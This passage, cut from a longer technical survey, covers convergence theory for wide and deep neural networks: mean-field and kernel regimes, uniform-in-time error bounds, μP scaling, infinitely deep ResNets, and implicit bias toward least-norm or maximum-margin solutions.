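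They estimate that, for an information exponent of k, the infinite network learns in time of order d^((k−2)/k), whereas a network of polynomial width needs time of order d^((k−2)/2). With d = 10,000 and k = 4, these times are of order 100 and 10,000. The infinite network learns faster because of neurons whose initial alignment α is above 0.1, compared with a typical 0.01. Only about one neuron in 10²³ starts that well aligned, so no network that anyone could train contains one.

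Chizat and Bach's theorem allows the flow to use neurons this rare, so a fast rate for the infinite network can be useless for finite ones. Proving convergence at practical widths requires showing that the infinite network does not depend on such neurons.

Some restriction on the target is also unavoidable, because Goel and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent needs more than polynomial resources to learn some families of networks with one hidden layer.

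### Errors that stay bounded for all time

The results above control the error until the network has learned the target to a fixed accuracy. Reaching higher accuracy can take much longer, especially if the loss falls only polynomially, as it does for the smooth ReLU targets. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) proved a bound that holds at all times if the loss of the infinite network falls fast enough.

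Their main observation is that the landscape flattens as the loss falls. The function J(w|μ) is an average of the network's errors multiplied by the output of a neuron with weights w. Its second derivative is an average of the same errors multiplied by the neuron's second derivative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most C√E(t), where E(t) is the amount by which the infinite network's square loss exceeds the lowest possible value. Errors therefore grow by a factor of at most

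exp(C ∫ √E(s) ds), where s runs from 0 to t,

instead of e^(Lt). The next table gives this factor for different speeds of learning, with C = 1.

| Excess loss E(t) | Growth factor by t = 100 | Growth factor by t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁴³ | about 10⁴³⁴³ |
| (1 + t)^(−1) | 7 × 10⁷ | about 10⁸⁶ |
| (1 + t)^(−2) | 101 | 10,001 |
| (1 + t)^(−3) | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| (1 + t)^(−4) | 2.7 | 2.7 |

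If the loss E(t) falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the factor stays bounded for all time. Each neuron's speed is at most a constant times √E(t), so under the same condition every neuron travels a finite distance and settles at a limit. The flow therefore converges to a network with the lowest possible loss.

Bounded growth is not enough to finish the proof, because the sampling error keeps displacing the neurons throughout training. Even without amplification, their displacement could grow like t/√m. Glasgow and Bruna avoid this by bounding only the difference in output between the finite and mean-field networks, a type of bound known as weak propagation of chaos.

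We can see why this helps by considering one eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h. Let X be the displacement along it and ε the sampling error in the output, of order 1/√m. A unit of displacement changes the output by √h, and the output error pushes the neurons with a force of at most √h·ε. In the worst case,

dX/dt = −hX + √h·ε.

The displacement settles at ε/√h, which is large when h is small, but it changes the output by only √h·ε/√h = ε. With ε = 0.001 and h = 10⁻⁶, the displacement approaches 1, while the output changes by at most 0.001. This also fits the earlier simulations, in which the neurons drifted away from their copies as the outputs grew closer.

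The remaining difficulty is the second-order terms, which Glasgow and Bruna can control only up to a time of about m^(1/6). After that, like Chizat and Bach, they use the fact that gradient flow never raises the loss. If both networks have a low loss at that time, their outputs therefore stay close to the target and to each other. Since the infinite network's loss at time m^(1/6) is about m^(−c/6), the final bound on the squared difference in output is

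(a polynomial in d) × m^(−min(1, c/6)),

up to logarithmic factors. The error reaches the ideal order 1/m only if the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−6). With a loss that falls like t^(−3), it is of order 1/√m. At exactly t^(−2), a modified proof still gives a power of 1/m, with an exponent of at most 1/8.

When the loss falls faster than t^(−2), a network of width polynomial in d and 1/ε can reach an excess loss of ε. The same holds if the fast decay starts after an initial phase of length proportional to log d. The general theorem also covers training on a finite sample with discrete steps, for which polynomially many examples and steps are enough.

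The constants in the bound are very large. The width must be large compared with d·exp(20C(b + c/(c − 2))), where b ≥ 1 is the length of the initial phase and C ≥ 1 measures the smoothness of the problem. With b = C = 1 and c = 3, the exponential is e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. The theorem therefore describes how the required width scales, but it can't be used to choose the number of neurons in practice.

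An earlier result by Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) also used the decay of the loss, but it took the width to infinity before taking time to infinity. It therefore described the size of fluctuations around the limit but did not give a finite width that is enough for all time.

### Does the loss fall fast enough?

The rate for smooth ReLU targets always has an exponent above 2, which would satisfy Glasgow and Bruna's condition, but the two theorems together do not yet give a guarantee for finite ReLU networks. Glasgow and Bruna fix the output weights and assume bounded initial weights, data with Gaussian-like tails, and a smooth activation, such as a smoothed ReLU. They expect the result to extend to trained output weights but have not checked every detail. The ReLU rate also holds only when training starts close to the target.

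Glasgow and Bruna tested the decay condition on ReLU networks with both layers trained, using targets of four different degrees of smoothness. They approximated the infinite network with 32,768 neurons, trained until t = 512, and checked whether the integral of √E levelled off. It did in both 2 and 128 dimensions for every target except the roughest one in two dimensions, where it kept growing. In that case, the local rate of Chizat and colleagues predicts a loss of order t^(−2), the borderline rate at which the integral becomes infinite.

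In a further experiment with neurons on an ordinary sphere, Glasgow and Bruna replaced the smooth target density with a singular one. The infinite network still converged to the target, but too slowly for the theorem to apply. It isn't known whether finite networks stop following the infinite network in such cases, and Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether their condition is necessary. They point out that on many practical tasks the loss falls more slowly than t^(−2), so the question matters beyond these examples.

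## Networks with more than one hidden layer

The mean-field theorems so far cover networks with one hidden layer, apart from the simplified attention layer of Petit and colleagues. Extra layers make little difference to the kernel argument, which depends on the architecture only through the tangent kernel. They complicate the mean-field argument much more, because it relies on neurons that share no weights.

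### The tangent kernel of a deep network

The prediction equation d(f − y)/dt = −K(t)(f − y) holds for any differentiable model, including networks of any depth. The convergence proof still needs a kernel that starts with a positive smallest eigenvalue and changes little during training. Only the formula for the kernel differs from the one-hidden-layer case, and Jacot and colleagues compute the kernel one layer at a time.

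Take a fully connected network with standard normal weights and a factor of 1/√width in front of every sum over neurons. As the widths grow, the weighted sum that enters a neuron becomes Gaussian over the random choice of weights. Let C_ℓ(x, x′) be the covariance between its values on inputs x and x′ in layer ℓ. In the first hidden layer C₁(x, x′) = x·x′. For the next layer, draw a Gaussian pair (u, v) with the covariances given by C_ℓ and compute

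C_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] and Q_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = E[σ′(u)σ′(v)].

The tangent kernel starts from K₁ = C₁ and follows

K_{ℓ+1} = C_{ℓ+1} + K_ℓ·Q_{ℓ+1}.

The term C_{ℓ+1} comes from the top layer of weights. The product K_ℓ·Q_{ℓ+1} comes from all the layers below, whose gradients include the derivative of the activation above them as a factor. For one hidden ReLU layer, C₁Q₂ is the kernel x·x′(π − φ)/(2π) from the earlier proof, in which only the input weights are trained.

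The table is for two unit inputs 60° apart and the activation √2·max(z, 0), which keeps C_ℓ(x, x) equal to 1 in every layer.

| Hidden layers | C for the two inputs | K for the two inputs | K for an input with itself | Smallest eigenvalue of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 1.351 | 3 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 1.738 | 4 | 2.26 |

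The neurons' responses to the two inputs become more alike with depth, but the smallest eigenvalue of K grows because each layer adds its own contribution.

As a simplification, the recursion treats the weights in the forward and backward passes as independent, although backpropagation uses the same weight matrices in both. For a family of residual networks, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) proved in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that the resulting mean-square error per neuron at initialization is of order 1/m, uniformly over depth.

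At finite width, a small change in an early layer passes through every later layer, so a convergence proof must also bound how much the change grows. Three teams had done this by 2019. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved convergence for deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in the number of examples and layers. Zou and colleagues proved it for binary classification with deep ReLU networks. Du, Lee and colleagues treated smooth activations, with a width exponential in the depth for plain networks but polynomial for residual ones. In all three proofs, the weights stay near their starting point, a condition that the noisy training of Tsipory and colleagues does not require.

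### Why one distribution no longer describes the network

A mean-field network with two hidden layers, usually called a three-layer network, computes

H(x, k) = (1/m₁) × the sum over j of w₂(j, k)σ(w₁(j)·x),

f(x) = (1/m₂) × the sum over k of w₃(k)σ(H(x, k)).

Here j runs over the first hidden layer and k over the second. A neuron in the second layer has m₁ incoming weights, so its weight vector no longer lies in a space of fixed dimension.

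We cannot describe the network by the distribution of its middle weights w₂ either, because networks with the same distribution can compute different functions. Suppose each hidden layer has two neurons and the four middle weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the two 1s connect different first-layer neurons to different second-layer neurons, both first-layer signals reach the output. If both 1s start at the same first-layer neuron, the other first-layer neuron has no effect on the output.

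Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, describes each neuron by a random rule that gives its weights conditional on the neurons of the layer below. In the infinite-width limit, only the conditional mean of this rule matters. Nguyen calls the derivation non-rigorous, but it agreed with experiments. The paper trained five four-layer networks on MNIST, with 100 to 1,600 neurons per hidden layer, and the training curves of the wider ones nearly coincided.

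### Neuronal embedding

Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Global Convergence of Three-layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, made the limit rigorous by giving every neuron a permanent label. A neuronal embedding consists of two label spaces, each with a probability distribution, and three functions that specify the initial weights: w₁(c₁), w₂(c₁, c₂) and w₃(c₂). To build a finite network, we draw m₁ labels from the first space and m₂ from the second and read off the weights. The infinite network replaces averages over neurons with averages over random labels C₁ and C₂:

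H(x, c₂) = E[w₂(C₁, c₂)σ(w₁(C₁)·x)] and f(x) = E[w₃(C₂)σ(H(x, C₂))].

Training changes the three functions while the labels and their distributions stay fixed. With one hidden layer, a neuron's label can be its initial weights.

Because the same labels serve networks of every size, we can compare a finite network with the limit weight by weight. Pham and Nguyen proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every weight stays within

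e^(K(1+T^K)) · (1/√m_min + √ε) · √log(3(T + 1)m_max²/δ + e)

of its limit up to time T, where ε is the step size, K is a constant, and m_min and m_max are the smaller and larger width. With both widths at 10,000, ε = 0.0001, T = 1 and δ = 0.01, the factors after the first multiply to about 0.1. The input dimension does not appear, but the first factor can grow even faster with time than the exponential in the bound for one hidden layer.

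*A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2020), by the same two researchers, develops the embedding for any number of layers. Earlier rigorous derivations of the limit kept the first and last layers fixed or took one width to infinity before the other.

### Global convergence with two hidden layers

The theorem of Pham and Nguyen for three-layer networks has these premises:

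- The hidden activations are bounded and smooth, and the slope of the second one is never zero. The inputs and the derivative of the loss are bounded. Two tanh layers with the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors, linear for large ones) satisfy this.
- The initial weights are independent, and the first layer's weights have full support over the whole of d-dimensional space.
- Weighted sums of first-layer neurons can approximate any square-integrable function of the input.
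- If the output weights train, the initial loss is lower than that of a network whose output weights are all zero. If they stay fixed, some are not zero.
- The weights converge as time goes to infinity. In addition, the speed of the middle weights, averaged over the second layer, tends to zero uniformly over almost all first-layer neurons.

The loss then tends to the lowest value that any predictor can reach, provided that it is convex in the output.

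The proof uses the middle weight w₂(c₁, c₂), which moves at a speed equal to the average, over the data, of an error signal at neuron c₂ times the activation σ(w₁(c₁)·x). Suppose this speed is zero for first-layer neurons pointing in all directions. The error signal is then uncorrelated with a set of functions rich enough to approximate any function, so its average at almost every input must be zero. The error signal is the product of the loss derivative, w₃(c₂) and a slope that is never zero. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the premise about the initial loss ensures that some output weights are nonzero. The average loss derivative must therefore be zero at almost every input.

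Unlike the proof of Chizat and Bach, this argument does not use convexity. If the label is a function of the input, the loss only has to be zero wherever its derivative is zero. For example, the non-convex loss log(1 + (y − f)²) meets this condition.

As with one hidden layer, full support can be lost in the infinite-time limit, and the set of functions would then no longer be rich enough. Pham and Nguyen therefore apply the argument at a late but finite time. They show by a topological argument that the first layer has full support at every finite time. The uniform condition ensures that even rare first-layer neurons receive almost no error signal by that late time.

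They also proved that the network cannot reach the global optimum if the uniform condition fails. Given the other premises, the condition is therefore equivalent to the theorem's conclusion, and we cannot easily check it in advance. The theorem also gives no rate, and its version for finite networks takes the widths to infinity before taking time to infinity.

### Any number of layers, with correlated weights

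In a deeper network, independent initial weights make all neurons in the second hidden layer compute the same function. Each of these neurons averages infinitely many first-layer signals with independent weights, so by the law of large numbers they all receive the same input, the mean weight times the mean signal. The three-layer proof avoids this problem because it needs variety only in the first hidden layer.

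Pham and Nguyen (2020), in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to any depth by choosing correlated initial weights. Each middle neuron has one function that gives its incoming weights and another that gives its outgoing weights. Pham and Nguyen require the pair to have full support over all pairs of square-integrable functions, a condition they call bidirectional diversity.

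They proved that this diversity survives for any finite time by running the flow backwards. Any pair of weight functions at time T came from some initial pair, and full support guarantees that some neurons started close to that initial pair. The last hidden layer therefore always contains neurons close to any given function of the input, and the argument about vanishing speeds applies to the output weights. The proof again assumes convergence, with a uniform condition on the output weights. The correlated initialization also differs greatly from the independent weights that are standard in practice.

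### Collapse under 1/m scaling

If the independent weights have mean zero, the signal disappears in the infinite-width limit, because an average of m independent terms of order 1 with mean zero has size about 1/√m. At width 10,000 with tanh activations, the second hidden layer's activations are therefore about 0.01 and the third's about 0.0001. The error signal shrinks in the same way as it propagates backward.

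A weight changes at a speed equal to the product of the activation below it and the error signal above it. In a network with three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each, these quantities have the following orders of magnitude on the scale that mean-field learning rates use.

| Weights | Activation below | Error signal above | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first layer | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
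| First to second layer | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second to third layer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Third layer to output | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

All four speeds go to zero as the width grows, so the infinite network starts at a stationary point and stays there. With two hidden layers, the activations and error signals at the weights between them are of order 1, so training can start. Yang and Hu also note that with this initialization a deep network's function stays at its initial value. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier proofs that features and gradients vanish in networks deeper than four layers. For tanh, which is zero at zero, the calculation above shows that the problem already occurs with four layers of weights.

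### The maximal update parametrization

The maximal update parametrization (μP) of Yang and Hu avoids the collapse. To compare it with the others, we write all networks without factors in front of the sums. A factor of 1/m on weights of order 1 then becomes an initial variance of 1/m², with the learning rate adjusted to match. Chen and colleagues list the scales below. Each entry gives the initial variance followed by the learning rate, where η is a base rate that does not depend on width.

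| Weights | Standard | Kernel (1/√m) | Mean-field (1/m) | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, η/m | 1, η | 1, ηm | 1, ηm |
| Hidden | 1/m, η/m | 1/m, η/m | 1/m², η | 1/m, η |
| Output | 1/m, η/m | 1/m, η/m | 1/m², η/m | 1/m², η/m |

The mean-field scaling and μP differ only in the initial variance of the hidden matrices. They coincide for networks with one hidden layer, which have no such matrices.

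At width 10,000, a hidden weight under μP starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001, or 1%, during training. The 10,000 initial weights feeding a neuron in the next layer have random signs, so together they contribute about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 to its input. The changes are aligned, so they add up to about 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. The initial weights keep the signal from vanishing as it passes through the layers, and the changes contribute equally to the neuron's input, so the features change during training.

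Yang and Hu tested the learning rates with ReLU networks of two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The largest usable rate shrank like 1/m in the standard parametrization and stayed constant under μP. They derived the infinite-width limit using Tensor Programs, in which they wrote training as a sequence of matrix products and coordinatewise functions and then computed the distribution of the entries in each vector.

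### Features that move and stay independent

Chen and colleagues used this technique to ask whether a deep μP network can stop at a bad point. For each training input, consider the pattern of activations across the neurons of a layer. They proved that in the infinite-width limit, the n patterns in each layer are linearly independent after any number of gradient descent steps, although they move far from their initial values. The theorem has two assumptions:

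- No two training inputs are orthogonal, and no input has inner products of equal size with two others. Random inputs from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1.
- The activation has two continuous derivatives, both bounded, and takes each value at only countably many points, as does its derivative. No sum of a_iσ(b_i z + c_i) with distinct |b_i| is constant, unless every a_i b_i is zero. A similar condition applies to the product of shifted copies of σ and σ′.

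Sigmoid, tanh and SiLU qualify, but a linear activation does not. Its features also cannot be linearly independent when there are more examples than input dimensions.

The result about global optima follows in one step. Let z_i be the pattern in the last hidden layer on example i, and r_i the derivative of the loss there. One step changes the output weights by

−η(r₁z₁ + … + r_nz_n).

If the weights have stopped changing, this sum is zero. Since the patterns are linearly independent, every r_i must be zero, which for the square loss means the network fits every example.

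The proof of independence is by induction over training steps and, within each step, over the layers, first forward and then backward. Chen and colleagues split the input to a neuron into a Gaussian part, which comes from the random initial weights, and a part that depends on earlier steps. The covariance of the new Gaussian part in one layer equals the matrix of inner products between the latest changes in the layer below. If those changes are linearly independent, the Gaussian part contains new randomness that earlier steps cannot cancel. The condition on the activation then ensures that the nonlinearity preserves this independence. Under mean-field scaling with independent weights, the Gaussian part vanishes in the limit, so this proof fails.

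The corollary assumes a strong form of convergence, in which the weights stop changing after a finite number of steps. Gradient descent usually approaches a limit without reaching it. The theorem does not bound the smallest eigenvalue of the features' Gram matrix from below, so the features could still become linearly dependent as the number of steps goes to infinity. With the logistic loss, r_i is never zero, so the corollary shows only that the weights never stop changing.

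Chen and colleagues measured both properties in networks with three hidden layers and SiLU activations, at ten widths from 8 to 4,096. They did ten runs per width, training for 1,000 full-batch steps on 10 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles with labels ±1. They recorded how far the features moved relative to their initial size, and the smallest eigenvalue of the 10 × 10 matrix of inner products between the features. They then repeated the eigenvalue measurement on the initial and final features together.

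| Parametrization | Features move | Smallest eigenvalue, final features | Smallest eigenvalue, initial and final features together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | hardly | stays high | falls with width |
| Kernel | hardly | stays high | falls with width |
| Mean-field | yes | falls with width | falls with width |
| μP | yes | stays high | stays higher than the others |

In the standard and kernel networks, the features barely changed during training, which explains the low value in the last column. With tanh, which the theorem covers, the features moved, but their diversity decreased gradually with width. ReLU networks also learned features under μP, although the theorem does not cover them. The experiment tests the claim about features but not whether training can get stuck, because ten images are very few for networks this wide, and Chen and colleagues report that training loss fell below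 0.05 at every width.

### Residual networks of infinite depth

In a residual network, each block adds a correction to the hidden state. If there are S blocks and each correction is scaled by 1/S, the hidden state approaches the solution of a differential equation as S grows, with depth as the time variable.

*Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (2024) proves that, for infinitely deep ResNets with residual blocks of any width, gradient flow converges exponentially fast to a global minimizer if the loss is already small enough at initialization. Earlier work on such networks had shown optimality only under the assumption that gradient flow converges. The proof uses a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality that holds only near a minimizer. Peyré describes extending such local results to global ones as an open problem.

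Convergence to a global optimum requires some condition on the starting point or the target. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* gives examples of very deep linear residual networks whose loss tends to ½ although the optimum is 0. A network with a single number as input shows how this happens. Suppose each of S blocks multiplies its input by 1 + w/S, with w = 0 at the start, and the network is trained on the example x = 1, y = −1. The output starts at 1, and gradient flow lowers all S factors together. The gradient for each factor contains the product of the others, so for S ≥ 2 it vanishes as the factors approach zero. The output tends to 0 and the loss to ½, although one factor of −1 and S − 1 factors of 1 would fit the example exactly. In the limit of infinite depth, the total multiplier is always positive, so the network cannot represent the target.

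Recent work mostly identifies the limit of training without proving that training reaches an optimum. Yao and colleagues scale the correction from each of S blocks by 1/√S, so the random corrections add up to order 1 and the hidden state follows a random path. They studied the correlation that arises because backpropagation reuses the forward weights. After one step of training, this correlation no longer disappears as width grows, but it contributes only about 1/S² per block, or 1/S in total, so its effect disappears as depth grows. They proved convergence to a limiting system for a fixed number of training steps, taking width to infinity before depth and assuming that certain covariance matrices stay non-degenerate.

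Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, return to the factor 1/S and obtain a simpler limit, which is gradient descent on the differential equation itself, with Gaussian initial weights. For blocks of m neurons and a hidden state of dimension p, the gap between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

1/S + √(p/(Sm)) + an error from representing the data in p dimensions.

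With S = 100 and m = p = 1,000, the first two terms are 0.01 and 0.1. The second term depends on S and m only through the total number of neurons, Sm, so 100,000 blocks of one neuron each would give the same value. An earlier proof required m to be at least of order p. Given one prompt, the language model GPT-6 Astra found the argument that removes this condition.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of full-batch gradient descent, Chaintron and colleagues found that the error in the hidden states fell like p^(−0.34), close to the predicted p^(−0.325). They also proved that the gradient of the limiting loss changes at an almost bounded rate, which is the usual starting point for a convergence proof, but they did not prove that training reaches a global optimum. The constants in their approximation theorem may grow exponentially or faster with the number of steps, so the theorem does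 not extend to the long runs in which the loss would approach its minimum.

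## Which function each regime learns

Many functions fit the same n training examples, so a theorem that gradient descent converges to a global optimum does not determine the network's predictions on new inputs. Those predictions depend on which global optimum gradient descent reaches. This selection is called the algorithm's implicit bias.

### The least-norm fit in the kernel regime

With a fixed kernel and the square loss, we can write down the trained function. Let K be the n × n kernel matrix of the training inputs, and K(x, X) the row of kernel values between a new input x and the n training inputs. The output at x changes at the rate

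df(x)/dt = −K(x, X)(f − y),

where f − y is the vector of errors on the training examples. If the network starts with zero output, this vector equals −exp(−Kt)y. The integral of exp(−Kt) over all time is K⁻¹, so training ends at

f(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y.

If the network's initial output is a nonzero function f₀, training converges to f₀(x) + K(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), where f₀(X) is the vector of f₀'s values on the training inputs. Under 1/√m scaling with independent initial weights, f₀ is random and of order 1, so two training runs from different initializations give different predictions even at infinite width.

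Among all functions that fit the data, f has the smallest norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that weighted sums of the kernel can represent or approach. For f = α₁K(·, x₁) + … + α_nK(·, x_n), the inner product with any function g in this space is α₁g(x₁) + … + α_ng(x_n). If g is zero at every training input, the inner product is zero, and

‖f + g‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖g‖².

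Every other interpolant in the space has the form f + g, so its norm is larger.

The squared norm of the solution is y·K⁻¹y. For the two inputs 0.1 radian apart in the earlier example, it is about 2 if the labels are (1, 1) and about 109 if they are (1, −1). The norm is large for functions that the kernel regime learns slowly. It also equals the distance the linearized model's weights travel, about 1.4 in the first case and 10.4 in the second. The same bias appears in linear regression, where gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the shortest weight vector, a known result restated in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026).

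### Maximum margins under the logistic loss

With the logistic loss and separable data, the weights grow without bound, so we can only study the direction they approach. The direction is enough for classification, because multiplying a classifier by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted classes.

Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of a linear predictor converges to the maximum-margin classifier. The margin of a predictor f is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) over the training examples, and the maximum-margin classifier has the largest margin among predictors of norm 1. Up to scale, it is the predictor of least norm with y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example.

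Example i enters the gradient with a weight of about exp(−y_i f(x_i)). If one example has y_i f(x_i) = 10 and another has 20, the first counts about 22,000 times as much. Late in training, the weight vector therefore grows almost entirely along the examples closest to the decision boundary, which determine the maximum margin. Its direction converges very slowly. After the loss has fallen to one millionth, the remaining error in direction is typically of order 1/log(1,000,000), or about 0.07.

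Bach and Chizat review two extensions to infinitely wide ReLU networks:

- If only the output weights train and the input weights stay at random directions, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin classifier for an RKHS norm.
- If both layers train under 1/m scaling and the classifier converges in direction, its limit is the maximum-margin classifier for the variation norm.

Both norms measure the cost of writing f as a combination of neurons whose input weights have length 1:

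f(x) = ∫ a(η) max(η·x, 0) dτ(η).

Here η is a direction, τ is the uniform distribution over directions, and a(η) is the output weight of the neurons pointing along η. Many choices of a can give the same f, and each norm uses the cheapest one:

- RKHS norm: ‖f‖² = the smallest value of ∫ |a(η)|² dτ(η).
- Variation norm: Ω(f) = the smallest value of ∫ |a(η)| dτ(η).

For the variation norm, a may also concentrate on single directions.

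The absolute value appears because both layers train. A neuron with output weight a and input weights u contributes as much as a neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weight a‖u‖. Its total squared weight, a² + ‖u‖², is at least 2|a|‖u‖, with equality when |a| = ‖u‖. A limit on the squared weights of both layers therefore limits the sum of the absolute contributions. If the input weights are fixed, a limit on the squared output weights limits the sum of the squared contributions.

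### What the variation-norm theorem assumes

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* states the assumptions behind the second result. The initial neurons must point in all directions. Each neuron must have a counterpart that computes its negative, and the neurons must be able to fit any labels on the training inputs. The loss needs an exponential tail, like that of the logistic loss, but need not be convex. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of squared weight over directions, rescaled to total mass 1, and each example's share of the gradient both converge during training. Proving that they do is an open problem.

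Once the shares settle, a neuron's squared length grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how well its direction fits the labels of the examples whose shares are not negligible. The directions with the highest rate end up with nearly all the mass, and the shares concentrate on the examples with the smallest margin. Together, these two properties are the optimality conditions for the maximum variation-norm margin. As in the earlier global convergence theorem, full support at initialization ensures that no good direction is missing.

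The proof requires differentiable neurons, so it covers squared ReLU but not ReLU. The version for ReLU applies to the population loss and needs an additional assumption that Chizat and Bach consider arguably too strong. Neither version gives a convergence rate in width or time.

The kernel and variation-norm biases can appear in the same training run. Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network with weights of standard deviation 40, which makes early training lazy, and used a step size inversely proportional to the initial scale. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin classifier for the tangent kernel. Because the weights keep growing under the logistic loss, the network eventually left the lazy regime, and the classifier then moved to the variation-norm solution.

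### The cost of a single neuron

The two norms differ most for a function that one neuron can compute. Its variation norm is at most 1, because all the mass can be placed on one direction. To measure its RKHS norm, we first spread the neuron evenly over all directions within 30° of its own. If these directions cover a fraction p of the sphere, a(η) is 1/p on them and zero elsewhere. The integral of |a| is still 1, but the integral of a² is 1/p, and no other choice of a for the same function can reduce it by more than half.

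In three dimensions p is about 0.067, so 1/p is about 15, and in 15 dimensions p is about 7 in a million, so 1/p is about 140,000. As the cap shrinks towards the single direction, 1/p grows without limit. Bach and Chizat state the general rule that a function's RKHS norm is infinite unless the function is at least d/2 times differentiable. A ReLU neuron has a kink, so in high dimension its norm is infinite. Kernel methods can still approximate the neuron, but only with functions of very large norm.

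The tangent kernel, which arises when both layers train lazily, has a larger RKHS than the kernel for output weights alone. But it is still a fixed kernel with a squared norm, and does not let the network concentrate on a few directions.

### Three points and two curves

In one dimension we can draw the two solutions. Take neurons of the form max(x − b, 0), each with a breakpoint b where its slope changes, and let p(b) be the density of breakpoints. If a(b) is the output weight, the second derivative of the network's function at b is a(b)p(b). Leaving aside the cost of a straight-line part, we get

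- ∫ |a(b)| p(b) db = ∫ |f″(x)| dx, the total change of slope;
- ∫ a(b)² p(b) db = ∫ f″(x)²/p(x) dx, a weighted sum of squared curvature.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved an exact formula for the smallest weights with which an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network can represent a function f of one variable. If the size of the weights is measured as half the sum of their squares, and the biases are not counted, the minimum is the larger of ∫ |f″| and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|.

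Any function that fits the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) has an average slope of 1 between the first two points and −1 between the last two, so its total change of slope is at least 2. The tent 1 − |x| reaches this minimum with a single kink. Its sides must continue as straight lines beyond the data, because flattening out at −1 and 1 would raise the total to 4.

Of the functions that fit the data exactly, the natural cubic spline has the smallest integral of f″². It equals 1 − (3/2)x² + ½|x|³ between −1 and 1 and is straight outside that interval.

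| | Tent | Cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| Total change of slope | 2 | 3 |
| Integral of squared second derivative | infinite | 6 |
| Value at x = ½ | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Value at x = 2 | −1 | −1.5 |

The kernel regime produces the smooth curve. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved that a trained ReLU network of width m lies within order 1/√m of the interpolant whose difference from the initial function has the least weighted squared curvature. The weighting depends on the initialization. If the breakpoints start uniformly distributed and the initial output is zero, this interpolant is the natural cubic spline. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) attributes the smoothness to the breakpoints barely moving in this regime, which forces the curvature to spread over many neurons.

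Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, found that when the breakpoints move, they gather at training inputs where the error is large and opposite in sign to the error at neighbouring inputs. The learned function tends to be piecewise linear, like the tent. As in the earlier two-neuron example, training follows the kernel pattern instead if the output weights start much smaller than the input weights.

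More than one function can fit the same data with the least variation norm. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) have slopes 0, 1 and 2 between them. Joining them with straight segments gives a total slope change of 2, and so does a curve that follows (x − 1)² between x = 1 and x = 2 and straight lines elsewhere. Savarese and colleagues fitted 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons under a very small penalty on the weights, and both networks reached the lowest possible norm, 4.35, with visibly different functions.

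With more than one input, the second derivative is replaced by a quantity built from integrals over hyperplanes (the Radon transform of a power of the Laplacian). *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) shows that the variation norm is the integral of this quantity's absolute value, and Jin and Montúfar obtain a weighted squared norm of an analogous quantity for wide networks trained by gradient descent. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) treats one-dimensional functions on a bounded interval, where the norm also depends on the function's slope and intercepts.

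### Square loss when the neurons move

The tent is the interpolant of least variation norm, but no general theorem shows that mean-field training with the square loss finds such functions. Town, Lewis and colleagues described the implicit bias of two-layer ReLU networks in regression as largely open in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026). With the square loss, the weights stop at a finite point once the network fits the data, and that point depends on the whole training path. The logistic loss instead makes the weights grow so large that their starting values matter less and less.

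Weight decay makes the learned function easier to identify. Because a² + ‖u‖² ≥ 2|a|‖u‖, penalizing the squared weights is equivalent to penalizing the variation norm. Chizat and Bach's global convergence theorem covers this penalty for smooth homogeneous neurons, so if the flow converges, its limit minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the variation norm. When the penalty is very small, this limit is close to the least-norm interpolant.

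Without a penalty, the most complete results concern orthogonal inputs and very small initial weights. In this case the smallest possible value of half the squared weight norm is

√(sum of y_i² over positive labels) + √(sum of y_i² over negative labels).

Two neurons attain the least norm, one active on all the positive examples and one on all the negative examples. Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient flow finds this solution if the network starts with suitable neurons. But a random neuron has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being active on 20 given orthogonal inputs, so the required width grows exponentially with n. Below that width, gradient flow misses the least-norm solution with high probability.

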